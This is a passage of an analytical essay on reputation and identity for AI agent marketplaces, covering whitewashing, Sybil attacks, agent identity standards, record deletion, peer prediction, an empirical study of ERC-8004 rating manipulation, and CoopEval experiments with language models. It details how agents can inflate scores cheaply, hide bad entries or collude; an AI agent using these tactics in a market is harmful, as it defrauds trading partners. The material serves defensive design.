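Friedman and Resnick worked out how much honesty is possible when agents can change their names freely. They use the honesty game with g = ℓ = 1, and everyone can look up what each name has done. In every period, newcomers replace a share α of the agents, so 1 − α acts like a discount factor. If names are permanent, deceiving a liar in its next meeting is enough to keep everyone honest. This punishment fails when names are free, because the liar returns under a new name and its partners are honest with it.

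If everyone were punished for any lie, a liar would gain nothing by taking a new name, but a single accident would end honesty, as it does with contagion. The remaining option is to treat newcomers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, established agents deceive newcomers with probability q, while newcomers are honest with established agents. Two newcomers are honest with each other, and so are two established agents in good standing.

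To find q, suppose an established agent lies, gains 1 and changes its name. It has another meeting with probability 1 − α. If it then meets an established agent, it may have to pay dues and get −1 instead of 1. If it meets another newcomer, it gets 1, although under its old name it might have collected dues and got 2. Newcomers make up about a share α of the population, so the expected loss is q(1 − α)[2(1 − α) + α]. Lying doesn't pay if

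q ≥ 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

With the smallest such q, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α).

| Average stay | How often newcomers pay dues | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 meetings | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10 meetings | 58% | 0.95 |
| 5 meetings | 69% | 0.89 |

Over an agent's whole stay, the loss comes to about half the payoff from one honest meeting. That is trivial for an agent that stays for 100 meetings, but not for one that stays for five.

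Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other equilibrium does appreciably better when the population is large and errors are rare but unavoidable. Established agents must do enough better than newcomers that they would rather keep their names than take new ones. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for established agents to take something from newcomers, because they then gain part of what the newcomers lose. Having newcomers start with small deals among themselves wastes more. Waiving dues after any period without a lie hardly helps, because in a large population someone almost always lies by mistake.

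Human markets already impose dues on newcomers. New eBay sellers may have to accept lower prices. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

### Entry fees and probation

A market can make the dues explicit by charging a fee F for each new name and trusting newcomers at once. A whitewasher gains g from a lie and pays F before its next meeting, so whitewashing doesn't pay if

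F ≥ g/δ.

Alternatively, the market can require k unpaid meetings, in which a newcomer delivers real data and gets nothing. This is enough if

δ(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) ≥ g.

The newcomer must be unable to profit from lying during these meetings, for example because nobody relies on its data yet. The two methods require the following when δ = 0.99.

| Gain from a lie, g | Minimum fee | Minimum unpaid meetings |
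|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.04 | 5 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 23 |
| 50 | 50.5 | 70 |

An honest newcomer will pay only if it expects to earn the fee back. Its future trade is worth 1/(1 − δ) honest meetings, which exceeds g/δ exactly when δ exceeds g/(1 + g). A fee therefore works only for agents patient enough to be honest with a fixed partner.

Errors in the checks raise the required fee. Suppose a flag makes a name worthless, and a check flags a share d of lies and a share f of honest deliveries. The fee must then be at least g/[δ(d − f)], which is 1/δ times the fine that worked for two partners. With g = 1, d = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the fee is about 5.05. An honest agent pays it once every ten meetings on average, which uses up half its earnings.

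Friedman and Resnick's main objection to fees is that agents value the same sum differently. In their example, agents stay for ten meetings on average, and wealthy agents value money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee has to be about 111 to stop wealthy agents from whitewashing, but a poor agent can expect to earn only 10 in total, so poor agents stay out.

The market could return the fees to existing members, but some would then stay just to collect them. This would be a bigger problem with software, since keeping an idle agent registered costs almost nothing. Members could post a refundable bond instead, but someone would have to judge when an agent forfeits it.

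Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one irreplaceable name per market, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Agents deceive anyone who uses an ordinary name, so no one gains by returning under an ordinary name. Full honesty is then possible again, apart from errors, and poor agents aren't shut out. For AI agents, the issuer would have to decide who counts as a person. If every company qualified, an operator could get more identifiers by setting up more companies.

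### Many names at once

A whitewasher uses one name after another, whereas the attacker in a Sybil attack uses many names at once, often to praise each name from the others. An entry fee that deters whitewashing may not deter a Sybil attack. Ten names at a fee of 1 cost 10, but the praise posted under them might win a sale on which the attacker can steal 50.

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of scoring rules can't resist attacks in which an agent creates extra names. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, sets out the result for rules that compute scores from a network of how much each agent trusts every other. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of trust, so that swapping two agents' places also swaps their scores. It is rank-sybilproof if an attacker can never use extra names to catch up with an agent that used to rank above it. No symmetric rule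 is rank-sybilproof, even if the attacker can add only one name.

Suppose an attacker ranks last among ten agents. It creates ten new names and has them rate each other in the same pattern as the original ten. A symmetric rule scores agents only by the pattern of ratings, so the copy of the top agent gets the same top score as the original. PageRank, the method Google built its search engine on, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable to this attack.

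Resisting Sybils thus requires a rule that treats some agents as special. For example, each buyer can measure trust from its own position. Under the max-flow rule, trust flows between agents like water through pipes, and a seller's score is the most that can reach it from the buyer. An attacker can pass any amount of trust among its names, but none of them can score more than the attacker could have scored with a single name.

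Loiseau adds that max flow is still not rank-sybilproof. If part of a rival's score comes from trust that passes through the attacker, the attacker can withdraw that trust and overtake the rival without raising its own score. A related rule, PathRank, prevents this too.

Under these rules, two buyers can give the same seller different scores, and such disagreements can spread when agents punish each other based on private opinions. Everyone could instead measure trust from the same few agents, but the market would then depend on those agents. The rules also give a score of zero to both Sybils and honest newcomers that nobody trusts yet.

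A limit on each name isn't enough either. If an attacker has earned a score of 10 and 100 of its names each reach that score, together they have 1,000. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, show that max flow allows this attack. They argue that a rule should keep the total gain across all an attacker's names in proportion to the work the attacker has really done. Protocols like the one in Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) have the same problem. That protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, so one party with 1,000 accounts could do 1,000 times as much.

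### Limiting losses through a network of trust

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies a joint limit to payments between AI agents. Its protocol gives each link in a trust network a monetary capacity. A buyer can pay a seller only if the links between them have enough unused capacity for the payment. The protocol reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback or a deadline passes.

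Suppose only two links lead from honest agents to an attacker's names, and each has a capacity of 10. Every payment from an honest agent to the attacker has to cross one of these links, so honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any time. The attacker can add names and links on its own side, but this doesn't raise the limit. In tests with 10,000 Sybils, exposure stayed at the limit, whereas two simple scoring rules without a trust network allowed 10,000 times as much. Because the protocol reserves capacity when a payment is made, it also stops 100 copies of one agent from using the same reputation at once.

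A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee to get an equal amount of capacity from one of the protocol's "TrustRoots", agents that everyone has to assume are honest. The fee therefore equals the most the seller could steal at the start. After each sale, good feedback adds capacity equal to the payment, and bad feedback permanently removes the capacity that the payment used. A seller that has honestly sold 1,000 worth of data may therefore be able to cheat for about 1,000 later. The temptation to cheat grows with reputation, as in Gatta and colleagues' model.

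The limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. This is a serious gap for goods that take a long time to check, such as forecasts. Malicious buyers can also use up honest agents' capacity by falsely giving them bad feedback. Zhang and colleagues prove that this damage is at most a fixed multiple of what those buyers have paid to honest agents.

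Resisting Sybils again makes it harder for honest strangers to trade. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. No combination of routes had enough capacity for 44 of the payments, and the protocol completed only 50, even with the most generous limits on routes. In denser artificial networks, it completed nearly all payments. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of one cent.

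### What current identity schemes prove

AgentValve gives each agent a lasting identifier and its own trust profile, but one client can register many agents, and the identifier doesn't show who that client is. In July 2026 there was still no shared way to prove who owns an agent or is responsible for it, as Constantin reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026). Several projects are working on parts of this problem.

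Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open specification that ties an agent's name to an internet domain. The Linux Foundation took it on in November 2026 with the support of eleven organisations, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026). The specifications are still drafts. According to the project's own page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, a successful check shows that the name belongs to a domain, that its registration is current, and that the other party holds the matching cryptographic key.

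An ANS name also includes a version number, so if ratings follow the full name, an operator may be able to clear its record by releasing a new version. If ratings follow the domain, the price of a domain acts as an entry fee. In that case, they should follow the domain the owner paid for, because owners can usually create subdomains for free. A competing proposal, DNSid, would also give each agent a lasting identity tied to a domain. Its developers have submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body.

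The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working mainly on agents inside organisations. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), proposed a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project doesn't aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. These external agents need reputations most. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The tenets can guide people who build identity systems, but don't certify any particular agent.

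At the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, engineers discussed how to distinguish a piece of software from a running instance of it. An exploratory session covered delegation and traceability, or how to show who authorised an agent and which other agents it passed work to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, stresses that identity and authority are separate. Knowing which software is making a request gives little basis for deciding whether to allow it, and an agent can prove that it has permission without revealing who gave it.

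None of these checks provides evidence of honesty. A fraudster with its own domain can pass all three ANS checks, and a verified agent with no history is still a newcomer. To deter lies, a market needs both a lasting name and evidence of conduct. Suppose a flag costs an agent W if it can't escape its name, and r is again the probability that it can't. A lie doesn't pay if

g ≤ r(d − f)W.

Accurate checks don't help if an agent can freely replace its name, because r is then zero. A permanent name doesn't help either if checks flag honest conduct as often as lies, since d then equals f. With g = 1 and W = 10, r has to be at least 0.11 for the accurate check (d = 0.9, f = 0.02) and at least 0.5 for the poor one (d = 0.3, f = 0.1).

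### Privacy

A lasting name also makes it easier to track the people an agent acts for. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Websites can already see that a person looked at flights. An agent's requests could also reveal why, and a shared identifier would let different services combine their data. Friedman and Resnick similarly point out that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity.

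Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that accountability doesn't require a real name, because the trouble usually comes from disposable identities and not from anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", events that people attend in person to get one pseudonym each.

Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers can work in a similar way without a physical event. A user creates a new key, hides it with a random number and sends it to an issuer in a message signed with their real identity. The issuer checks that this person has never had an identifier for this market, then signs the hidden key without seeing it. The user removes the random number to get a valid certificate. Other agents can verify the certificate, but neither they nor the issuer can tell whose it is. The issuer could still guess the owner by watching which new name appears soon after a request, so users should wait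 a random time before using their certificates.

This protects people's privacy across markets but not within one, where everything done under the same name remains linked. Someone has to decide how wide each market should be. A single identifier for all online trade would give buyers more evidence and stop cheats from escaping a bad record by moving to another market, but it would also connect purchases that people want to keep apart.

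If agents can't replace their names, an honest agent with a false entry on its record can't start again. Schemes with permanent names therefore need a way to correct errors or let old entries expire.

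## Who writes the record: feedback, evidence and logs

A permanent name ties an agent to its record, but the record deters lying only if its entries are accurate. The theorems about records assume that every meeting produces an entry automatically and that nobody can change it. On most platforms, customers decide whether to write an entry and what it says, and sellers have reasons to influence both.

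### When agents can edit their own records

In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei lets agents in a very large population edit their records before each meeting. The next partner sees only the edited record and doesn't know how long the agent has been in the market.

Suppose first that agents can erase entries. An agent can always delete its latest entry and go back to the record it had before, so the value of its record never falls. A bad entry is then no threat, and agents will be honest only if a good entry brings them a reward. Let c be the smaller of g and ℓ, which is the least that an honest act can cost. Each honest act must raise the agent's future value by at least c(1 − δ)/δ on average. But that value always lies between 0 and 1 + g, so it can't keep rising. Over its whole life, an agent can therefore expect to be honest in at most

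(1 + g)/c × δ/(1 − δ)

meetings. With g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, that is 396 meetings, even if the agent stays in the market for a million.

Most earlier models need only one number, δ, to represent both an agent's patience and its chance of staying in the market. Here the two have different effects. A longer life raises δ, which normally helps honesty, but it also makes those few hundred honest meetings a smaller share of the total. The table shows this effect for g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and a patience of 0.99. The middle column follows from Pei's proof and holds in every equilibrium.

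| Average stay in the market | Upper limit on share of honest actions | Share in Pei's junior–senior equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 meetings | 97% | 10% |
| 100 meetings | 86% | 1% |
| 1,000 meetings | 30% | does not exist |
| 10,000 meetings | 4% | does not exist |

The last column comes from an equilibrium that Pei constructs for agents with intermediate lifespans, here with perfectly accurate checks. Agents with no good entry are juniors, and those with at least one are seniors. Seniors deceive everyone. Juniors are always honest with seniors and sometimes honest with each other, because one good entry makes them seniors. Each agent is honest about once and then profits by deceiving the juniors it meets. If agents stay too long, nearly everyone is a senior, and there are too few juniors to make seniority worth earning.

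This equilibrium requires g to be greater than ℓ, the reverse of the usual condition for first-order records. An agent with the best possible record can't improve it by being honest, so it always deceives. Its record is worth having only if others are still honest with it, and more readily than with agents that might be honest in return. They will do this only if they give up less by being honest with a deceiver than with an honest partner.

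Now suppose that agents can add entries but not erase them. An agent can write today any record that it could have tomorrow, so its value never rises, and only the threat of a bad entry can keep it honest. If checks are perfect, this threat is enough to keep agents honest with anyone whose record shows no deceit, and invented praise changes nothing. If checks make mistakes, false flags also lower the value of honest agents. That value can fall only so far, which limits the number of honest meetings. The limit is d/f times what it is when agents can erase entries. With the accurate check (d = 0.9, f = 0.02) it is about 18,000 meetings instead of 396, and with the poor one (d = 0.3, f = 0.1) it is about 1,200. Where checks are good, a platform should worry more about deleted complaints than about fake praise.

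An earlier version of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* mentions restaurants that bribe customers to remove bad reviews from Yelp, and cites evidence that bribes and harassment by sellers have distorted online ratings. The theorem still holds if each deletion has a small cost, such as a $10 gift card, or if agents can erase entries most of the time but not always.

Deletion works in this model because partners can't tell that anything is missing. Yelp, for instance, shows how many ratings a restaurant has but not how many people ate there. If every meeting left a numbered entry, a deletion would leave a gap, and partners could treat the gap as a bad entry.

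### Why a cheated buyer may stay silent

A review helps later buyers, but the buyer who writes it may never deal with the seller again and so may gain nothing from the effort. If the seller can also rate the buyer, a complaint may bring a bad rating in return. Wolitzky reports that Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) found strong evidence of retaliation in eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. The two sides' ratings were highly correlated. Sellers often rated a buyer shortly after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative.

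In 2008 eBay switched to one-sided feedback, in which only sellers receive ratings. Sellers can no longer retaliate through ratings, but the change also removes information about buyers, which a second-order record needs when both sides can cheat. A platform could instead hide both ratings until both have arrived or a deadline has passed, so that neither side can base its rating on the other's.

Even without retaliation, many unhappy buyers leave no review. Pei cites a finding by Nosko and Tadelis that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although their survey found that a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied. So a seller's percentage of positive reviews is almost always close to 100. The share of all its sales that led to a positive review would be more informative to buyers, but a platform can calculate that only if it also counts unreviewed sales.

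### Paying for honest reports

A platform could pay for reviews, but a flat payment rewards false reviews as much as true ones. If nobody can check a review directly, the platform can still compare it with another buyer's review of the same seller. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a method for this, called peer prediction, in 2005.

Suppose 10% of sellers always deceive, the rest are always honest, and each buyer uses the accurate check. Before a buyer buys, the probability that another buyer's check flags the same seller is 0.108. If the first buyer's own check raises a flag, the seller is probably a deceiver, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the other buyer also sees a flag rises to 0.753. If the first buyer's check is clean, that probability drops to 0.030.

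The platform turns each report into the matching forecast, p. A report of a flag means p = 0.753, and a clean report means p = 0.030. It then pays the buyer

1 − (x − p)²,

where x is 1 if the other buyer reports a flag and 0 otherwise. This is a quadratic scoring rule, which pays the most on average when the forecast equals the true probability. If the other buyer reports truthfully, the expected payments are as follows.

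| What the buyer saw | Reports a flag | Reports clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Clean | 0.45 | 0.97 |

A false report costs the buyer 0.52 in either case. The platform would have to multiply all payments by about 1.9 to deter a bribe of 1. It could also charge each reporter a fixed fee to cover the payments on average.

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but so is every buyer always reporting "clean". In that second equilibrium, a buyer is paid 0.999 for reporting "clean" and 0.43 for reporting a flag. Truthful reporting pays 0.95 on average, so buyers would earn more if they all ignored their checks.

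A later scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh removes the reward for constant reports. In a simplified version, two buyers each gain 1 point if their reports on the same seller agree, and lose 1 point if their reports on two different sellers agree. Buyers who always report "clean" score 0, and truthful buyers score about 0.14 on average. Buyers who collude can average 0.5 by flagging every seller whose name begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, if half of all sellers have such names. An operator with many buyer names can do this alone.

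Peer prediction also weakens as a market becomes more honest. If only 1% of sellers are deceivers, a flag is more likely to be a mistake, and the loss from a false report under the quadratic rule drops from 0.52 to 0.08. At 0.1%, it is about 0.001. If every seller is certain to be honest and errors are independent, a flag doesn't help predict what the next buyer will see, and the incentive to report truthfully disappears. The method needs correlated signals, as do McLean and colleagues' strict incentives for truthful talk. Buyers that run on the same AI model may have correlated signals because they make the same mistakes, and the rule would reward them for agreeing on those mistakes.

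### ERC-8004: an open registry in practice

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep so that no single party can delete entries. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing the agent. A reputation registry stores ratings, and a validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

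The rules on who may rate an agent have changed. In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task had to authorise its client to give feedback. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, required a signed permission from the rated agent, which according to the text would only partly prevent spam. A cheating agent could therefore avoid a bad rating by withholding its signature, which is much like erasing the entry. The January 2026 version needs no permission, as the function list in ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* shows, so anyone can add entries.

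For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May. They also downloaded the files these entries link to, and matched them with transaction fees and x402 payments. The data cover 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
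|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
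| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. The 3%, 4% and 15% figures count services that agents declare, whether or not those services answer requests. On Ethereum and Base, 1% of wallets hold more than half of all registered agents. Some of these wallets belong to platforms that register agents for their users, so those platforms don't necessarily run every agent they hold.

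The ratings are hard to compare because the standard lets reviewers record any number under any label. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. On Base, 730 entries are revenue figures, mostly in the thousands. A simple average of these entries has no clear meaning, and a single entry can shift it to any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

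A cap on ratings would help only a little. If the maximum is 100, an agent with n ratings and an average of m needs

n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

fake ratings of 100 to reach a score of τ. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer ratings than that, and the median agent needs just one. On Base, that one costs $0.0027 in fees, while the median agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70.

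Few ratings come with any evidence of a deal. Reviewers can attach proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested whether reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of transfer that x402 uses, and only 6.2% had. The others may still have dealt with the agents they rated, by paying in another way or using a free service, but there is no evidence of this on the blockchain.

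The Sybil figures are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first funds from the same source, directly or through a chain of wallets, but a platform could fund wallets for unrelated users. The behaviour of the largest groups still supports the suspicion of common ownership. They moved through long lists of agents and gave the same scores under the same labels, and one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Where some unflagged ratings remained, the flagged ones had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

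The standard's designers never meant the plain average to serve as a trust score. They expected users to choose which reviewers to count, and other services to build better scores from the raw ratings. Xiong and colleagues reply that reputations for reviewers do not yet exist, and that any service built on this data inherits its flaws. They recommend that the next version of the standard should:

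- define a single test for whether an agent is live, and hide inactive ones from search
- give each label a fixed unit and range
- use a median or trimmed mean, and limit how much each reviewer can affect it
- require each rating to refer to a payment or task, or at least mark those that do
- make influence more expensive as more money depends on a score, for example through deposits that a false reviewer forfeits
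- group reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, and cap each group's influence.

They have not built or tested these changes, and two have obvious weaknesses. An operator can pay its own seller from another wallet and get the money back, so proof of payment costs it little more than the transaction fee. Forfeiting deposits requires someone to decide which ratings are false. Grouping reviewers would do more against Sybils, but attackers can hide a common source of funds at some cost. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform that combines several of these ideas. Agents submit ratings with evidence, old ratings count for less, and a score based on few ratings carries less confidence. Chard tested Cairn against simulated lying and collusion.

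The registry has grown since May, but its ratings have not obviously improved. In early December 2026, ASPERN, a blockchain data service, counted about 2.36 million registrations. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings it read, and 92% of rated agents had only one rater. Ethereum's standards repository added two more drafts for AI agents in October, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*. One covers group decisions and the other links to agents' skills, tasks and identities, so neither changes how ERC-8004 collects feedback.

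Even genuine ratings may measure the wrong thing. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a study of Ethereum up to June 2026, found that more active agents had better reputations. It suggests this is probably because they had more chances to receive feedback.

### What a log entry needs

These failures suggest what a useful log should contain. In the earlier example of buying shipping prices, the log's purpose could be to let the next buyer judge the seller.

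| The log needs | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| Proof that the meeting took place | Anyone can invent ratings |
| What both sides did | Justified punishment looks like deceit |
| Every deal, including uneventful ones | Complaints have no total to compare them with |
| Protection from deletion | Agents erase their bad entries |
| A way to correct errors | False flags follow honest agents forever |

The first item is easiest to get before the deal, when buyer and seller can both sign an opening entry that names the parties, the goods, the price and a delivery deadline. The buyer pays only after the seller signs. This fixes the problem with the early ERC-8004 rule, because a seller that refuses to sign also loses the sale. The signature must be irrevocable, or the seller could withdraw it after cheating. Two names with the same owner can still sign entries for each other, so the log also needs some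 limit on Sybils.

After the deal, each side records what it did and what it received. If their accounts conflict, a hash can help settle the dispute. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the seller signs the hash of the file it sent, the buyer can't later present a different file as the one it received, and a third party can check whether the prices in that file were out of date.

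Merlini Ferrão (2026), in *On-Chain Input Trust Boundaries for ERC-8004 Agents*, proposes a log of this kind. Each entry holds hashes of the agent's input, its output and a description of its setup, including the model, so others could see whether the operator had changed the model since registration. But the agent's own software writes the log, and Merlini Ferrão concedes that an agent could log the correct hashes while also doing things it doesn't log. A countersignature from the other side partly solves this problem, since an agent can't leave out a deal that its partner has recorded.

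The log should include uneventful deals because complaints alone don't show how often a seller's deals go wrong. With the accurate check, an honest seller with 1,000 sales gets about 20 flags, and so does a seller that cheats in all 22 of its sales. If the log shows only flags, the two look the same. Signed opening entries provide the total number of deals automatically, and the log can count a deal as uneventful if the buyer raises no complaint by the deadline. Numbering each agent's entries makes deletions visible.

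Even a blockchain doesn't fully protect the record from deletion. ERC-8004 keeps scores on the blockchain permanently, and withdrawing a rating only marks it as withdrawn. But the supporting evidence is usually in a file stored elsewhere, which its host can delete. A hash reveals any change to that file but can't restore it.

Corrections should therefore add to a record without removing anything. If an arbitrator finds that a flag was wrong, it can attach a ruling, and later partners can ignore the flag. ERC-8004 already allows anyone to attach a response to a rating. This helps expose mistakes, but it also lets a cheat dispute every complaint, so partners have to know whose responses to trust. If an arbitrator clears too many flags, agents can in effect erase them again, with the consequences that Pei describes.

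### Who can read the log

A log can contain everything on this list even if each reader can see only part of it. Three basic arrangements are a central registry, several linked logs run by different organisations, and direct exchange between agents. A public blockchain is a shared registry with no operator that could restrict access.

| Arrangement | Who can read the details of a deal | What the next partner sees | Who can hide an entry |
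|---|---|---|---|
| Central registry | The operator | Whatever the operator shows | The operator |
| Public blockchain | Everyone | Everything | No one, except for files stored elsewhere |
| Federated logs | The operator of each log, for its own entries | Results from the logs it searches | An operator, or an agent that shows only its best log |
| Pairwise exchange | The two parties and anyone they tell | What the agent or its past partners pass on | Whoever has the only copy |

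A central registry can hold full details and publish only what the incentives require. It is the easiest way to run an undated flag like Bhaskar and Thomas's. But the operator learns about every deal, and everyone depends on its honesty, as with the hub in Benso's networks.

Readers of a public blockchain don't need to trust an operator, but clients who leave ratings there have little privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that under ERC-8004, anyone can link a client's ratings to each other and infer how that client trades or works. It adds that filtering reviewers, the intended defence against Sybils, makes this worse because readers must be able to identify the reviewers.

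Federated logs limit what each operator knows, but an agent may then have several records to choose from. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes one agent with separate registrations and scores on three blockchains and no proof that they belong to the same agent. The agent could in effect erase two of its records by showing partners only the best one. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of the same agents on different chains, so the choice of record could make a large difference. The operators could prevent this by using a common name for each agent and sharing at least its total number of deals.

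In pairwise exchange, agents keep signed receipts and show them to later partners. No outsider learns about a deal, but an agent will leave out the receipts that make it look bad. It could link its receipts by including the hash of each one in the next. A missing receipt in the middle would then break the chain, although the agent could still drop the most recent ones or keep two chains. To stop this, an outside witness could store each agent's latest receipt number and hash, so that the next partner could check that the chain it received was complete. The witness would know how many deals the agent had made but not what was in them.

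### What the law requires

Neither the EU nor the US has a general law that requires AI agents to log their deals with each other. The closest rule is in the EU's AI Act, which will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and users of these systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The rule was due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, 2026). It now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

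Even then, an agent that sells shipping prices will probably not count as high-risk. The logs are also meant for the companies involved and for regulators, and the Act does not give an agent's next trading partner access to them.

Some older laws on record-keeping apply whether or not a company uses AI. EU financial rules, for example, require firms that engage in high-frequency trading to keep accurate, time-ordered records of all their orders. Data protection law requires most organisations to document how they process personal data. It also gives people the right to have their data corrected if it is wrong and, in some cases, deleted. These rights can conflict with a permanent log if an entry reveals something about the person an agent acts for. A registry can reduce the conflict by keeping personal details in a separate file and only a hash in the permanent log, although the hash may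 still count as personal data if someone can link it to that person.

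## How language-model agents respond to reputation in experiments

The theorems show which equilibria exist, but not whether a group will reach one. *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2009) studied this in the laboratory with people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma that had a 90% chance of another round. Players who kept the same partner learned to cooperate. In groups of 6 and 14 with random rematching, no cooperative norm emerged, although Kandori's contagion result suggested that one could.

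Very small groups can sustain more cooperation. In *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future* (2009), Camera and Casari put anonymous strangers in groups of four, with a 95% chance of another round. Players cooperated about 60% of the time when they saw only their own meetings, and about 80% when they could also see what each identifiable member had done. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette studied noise in fixed pairs. Players sustained cooperation whether signals were perfect, noisy and public, or noisy and private, and they forgave more when signals were noisy.

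### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. One is the honesty game with g = ℓ = 1. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players choose whether to contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and whoever names the lower number gains at the other's expense.

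The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Their prompts told them to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues compared a single play of each game with these arrangements:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round and see what happened in each partner's last three rounds. A richer version adds the earlier histories of those partners' partners, and so on.
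- **Mediator:** players can let a program choose for them, and its choice depends on how many players do so.
- **Contract:** players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 100 means everyone cooperates.

| | Honesty game | Trust | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Average | Average after selection |
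|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single play | 10 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 89 | 33 | 36 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation | 41 | 67 | 17 | 4 | 32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, richer history | 36 | 43 | 10 | 2 | 23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 83 | 81 | 47 | 67 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 78 | 88 | 71 | 80 | 100 |

Contracts did best on average because they can remove the incentive to cheat. In the honesty game, a contract that makes a deceiver pay its partner 2 makes honesty the better choice whatever the partner does. But the experiment's software enforced every contract and recorded every action correctly. In a real market, someone would have to establish who cheated and collect the payment.

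The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. This selection raised the score for repetition from 59 to 99. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, because it would have needed separate payoffs for each combination of models. The score for reputation might also have risen as the weaker models disappeared.

### Why reputation did so badly

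Impatience can't explain the low score in the honesty game. A lie gains 1 and stays visible for three rounds. If partners deceive the liar in those rounds, its discounted loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, which is more than it gained by lying.

Even the simpler history in *CoopEval* includes what both sides did in each meeting, so it is a second-order record in the sense used earlier. The richer version is closer to an interdependent record. *CoopEval* therefore doesn't compare first-order with second-order records, and its results don't contradict the theoretical case for second-order ones.

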